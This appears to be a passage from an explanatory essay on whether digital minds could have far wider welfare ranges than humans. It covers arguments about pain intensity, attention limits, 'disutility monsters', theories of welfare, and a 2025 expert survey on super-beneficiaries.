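Shulman and Bostrom's other argument does not depend on size. They suggest that evolution adjusted pleasure and pain so that animals would put the right amount of effort into seeking or avoiding things. An animal can lose its chance to reproduce much faster than it can gain an equal advantage. A few moments in a fire may kill it, but a single meal matters much less because starving takes weeks. Pain may therefore have evolved to be more intense than pleasure, second for second. The designers of a digital mind could remove this imbalance and make its greatest pleasures as intense as the worst pain.

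Making the best human pleasure as intense as the worst pain could at most double a human's welfare range. Suppose human welfare runs from −100 to +20, a range of 120. Raising the top to +100 gives a range of 200, about 1.7 times as wide. If the best pleasure were worth almost nothing compared with the worst pain, the range would rise from just over 100 to 200.

To have a welfare range far above ours, a mind would need feelings more intense than human brains can produce. Shulman and Bostrom think this might also be possible, but they call it more speculative. If evolution made our feelings only as strong as was useful, stronger ones may be possible. But we can't infer from this how much stronger they could be, because human brains might already be close to the limit for any mind.

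A commenter on the Arb Research post describes how designers might increase the intensity of pain step by step. If two brains receive the same signals from an injury and differ only in that some of the neurons that cause pain are less sensitive in one of them, that brain probably feels less pain. Researchers could make a digital copy of a human brain and do the opposite, making those neurons more sensitive through a series of changes. If each change made the copy's worst pain 10 per cent more intense, 73 changes would make it about 1,000 times as intense without changing the number of simulated neurons.

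This is a better way to compare a machine with a human than counting operations, because each step changes only one thing. It still might not produce a number. The commenter doubts that there is always a fact about exactly how much more intense one pain is than another, and isn't sure that the copy could judge the difference correctly. It would also be hard to work out the combined effect of changes that strengthened some feelings and weakened others.

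More sensitive neurons might also make ordinary injuries hurt the copy more without making its worst possible pain any worse. This could happen if researchers adjusted its response to injury but didn't change whatever limits its pain. Similarly, a more sensitive microphone picks up quieter sounds but reaches its limit at a lower volume.

If designers can raise the maximum in this way, a small machine could have a wide welfare range. Making a machine larger also may not widen its range, since the part that produces feeling may not grow with the rest. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. They use this to argue that designers could build more efficient minds than ours by leaving out parts that add little to welfare. The same observation is a reason not to judge a mind's capacity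 for welfare by its total size.

### Can a feeling take up more than all of a mind?

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom consider a possible limit on how intense a feeling can be. If a feeling takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern, it is hard to see how it could become more intense. Extreme pain already seems to do this to people. If attention sets the limit, no machine could feel more intense pain than a person can.

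They reply that a larger mind that is "more conscious" could contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense feeling. Suppose a human can attend to four things at once and a machine can attend to 4,000. If everything each attends to hurts as much as possible, pain fills the attention of both, but the machine may have 1,000 times as much pain.

The reply drops the claim of greater intensity and relies on experience size instead, so the same objections apply. In particular, it is unclear whether extreme pain would involve a larger amount of pain in a mind with more attention, or would only drive out more of that mind's other thoughts.

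Attention may limit what observers can measure rather than what a mind can feel. Welfare Footprint researchers classify pain partly by its effects. They call a pain disabling if it never leaves the sufferer's attention, and excruciating if it also leads to risky or apparently irrational behaviour. The commenter on the Arb Research post suggests that excruciating pain may make an animal care very little about anything beyond the next few moments, but isn't sure what could distinguish an even worse pain.

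One possible measure of how much a mind is suffering is how much of its future it would give up for relief. A mind that would trade ten years of life to end a minute of pain might be suffering more than one that would trade only a year, or it might just care less about its future. Worse pain may also be possible even when observers run out of signs of it, just as an oven can be at 100 or 200 degrees when the thermometer only goes up to 50.

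Defining a pain's intensity by the attention it receives would also have strange results for simple minds. A creature that cannot weigh one concern against another might give every pain its full attention, so all its pains would count as excruciating. The commenter suggests that we might not regard such a creature as sentient. But if it were sentient, by this definition it could feel pain as intense as any human's despite having almost no mental life.

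The Arb Research post argues for a different limit, a maximum intensity shared by all minds capable of pleasure and pain. The post claims this follows from one of the best explanations of what it means for two people's pains to be equally intense. The commenter replies that the ratio of worst pain to greatest pleasure may differ between minds. Suppose Ann's worst pain is 20 times as intense as her greatest pleasure, and Ben's is 40 times as intense as his. They can't have the same maximum for both pleasure and pain, because if their greatest pleasures are equal, Ben's worst pain is twice as intense as Ann's.

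The author accepted that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal. One could still stipulate that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone, but then a machine's welfare range would equal a human's because of how we chose to measure it, whatever the machine was like.

### The disutility monster

A wide welfare range would let a mind suffer more as well as enjoy more. Saad and Bradley use the term "disutility monster" for a digital mind whose suffering, even if brief, is so severe that it matters more than all the other suffering in the world. They argue that natural selection has produced only a few of the possible minds, so we have little reason to assume that the worst kinds of suffering we know about are the worst possible.

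That argument concerns how a mind is built, and producing a disutility monster by size alone would be much harder under most of the rules. Suppose that all other suffering in the world at some moment equals that of a billion people (an invented figure) each suffering as much as a person can. Under the linear rule, a single mind could match it with a billion times the computing power of a human brain, or about 5,000 clusters of 200,000 chips. Under the square-root rule, it would need about 5 trillion such clusters.

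A machine could suffer terribly without getting near its worst. If the mind in the 200,000-chip cluster were a thousandth of the way from neutral to its lowest point, then under the linear rule it would be suffering as much as 200 people in the worst agony they can feel. Under the square root, its suffering would be a little less than half that of one such person. We cannot tell from the welfare range alone whether the machine will be happy or miserable.

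Designers might be able to give a mind a welfare range that extends further in one direction than the other. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher David Pearce's proposal that biological minds could run on "gradients of bliss" instead of alternating between pleasure and pain. A mind whose welfare ran from 0 to +100 would have half the range of one that ran from −100 to +100, and it could not suffer. Nobody knows how to build such a mind or how to check that a mind has this range.

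Preventing extreme suffering matters on a wider range of moral views than creating extreme happiness does. Some philosophers think we have no reason to create additional happy beings but strong reason not to create miserable ones. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest that people who disagree about whether to create super-beneficiaries might still agree on measures to prevent the efficient production of misery, even if humans had to give something up.

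### Preferences and other goods

If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a larger mind doesn't necessarily have more welfare to gain. The standard mathematics of preference describes only how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with another, so it can't show that a machine's desires are stronger than a person's. Some philosophers respond by giving every agent's preferences equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. Psychological complexity or the emotions that accompany a desire might justify giving some preferences more weight, but someone would have to explain how much weight each factor adds.

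Size has a clearer role in objective-list theories, which hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a person in themselves. A larger machine could know more than any human. It could also carry out projects with far more levels of planning, and on one account that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, more levels of planning make an achievement more valuable. On these theories, a machine could have a wider welfare range than a human even if its pleasures and pains were no more intense.

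The increase might still be limited. The Arb Research post points out that, on some of these theories, the best life contains a balance of goods. A machine that pursued mathematics without ever getting bored might achieve a great deal but lack friendship. Additional knowledge might also have diminishing value, so that the millionth theorem would add less to the machine's life than the tenth.

### What experts expect

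For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Participants then considered the digital minds whose capacity for welfare was more than 1,000 times an ordinary person's, and estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare these would account for ten years after the first one.

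The most common answer was 0 per cent. The median was 7.5 per cent and the mean 23.1 per cent, so a minority gave much higher figures. The same experts' median estimates implied that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much welfare capacity as a billion humans.

Sceptics doubted that anyone could overcome the technical barriers in ten years, and saw little commercial reason to try when smaller systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought extra computing power would bring finer distinctions between feelings rather than a proportional increase in capacity. Others questioned whether it makes sense to say that one being has 1,000 times the welfare capacity of another.

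On the other side, some participants saw no reason for welfare capacity to level off near the human level, and suggested that utilitarians might deliberately create minds above that level. Some also argued that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. That argument assumes that humans have a much wider range than insects, which is disputed. Others mentioned faster hardware, which would not widen a mind's range at any moment. Caviola and Saad also counted speed as a way for a mind to become a super-beneficiary, so a participant who gave a high answer to their question did not necessarily expect feelings beyond the human range.

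A low answer doesn't show that the participant considered super-beneficiaries very unlikely, because the survey asked for median estimates. Someone who saw a 30 per cent chance that super-beneficiaries would dominate and a 70 per cent chance that none would exist should have answered 0. If one digital mind in a thousand had 1,000 times the capacity of the others, and all used the same share of their capacity, that small group would account for about half of the total welfare. Participants noted that super-beneficiaries might therefore contribute either almost nothing or almost everything.

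The sample probably included too many people who think digital minds are plausible or important, since most participants had some connection to effective altruism, the online forum LessWrong or AI safety. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad recommends adjusting the survey's forecasts for selection bias. People who take digital minds seriously may also be more open to super-beneficiaries, so a more representative group might have been even more sceptical. The survey also excluded digital minds with much less welfare capacity than a human. If those are numerous, super-beneficiaries would account for a smaller share of the total.

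Caviola and Saad noticed that participants said little about the published arguments for super-beneficiaries. They could not tell whether the sceptics had rejected those arguments or never encountered them, so they suggest presenting the arguments to experts in a future survey and asking how strong each one is.
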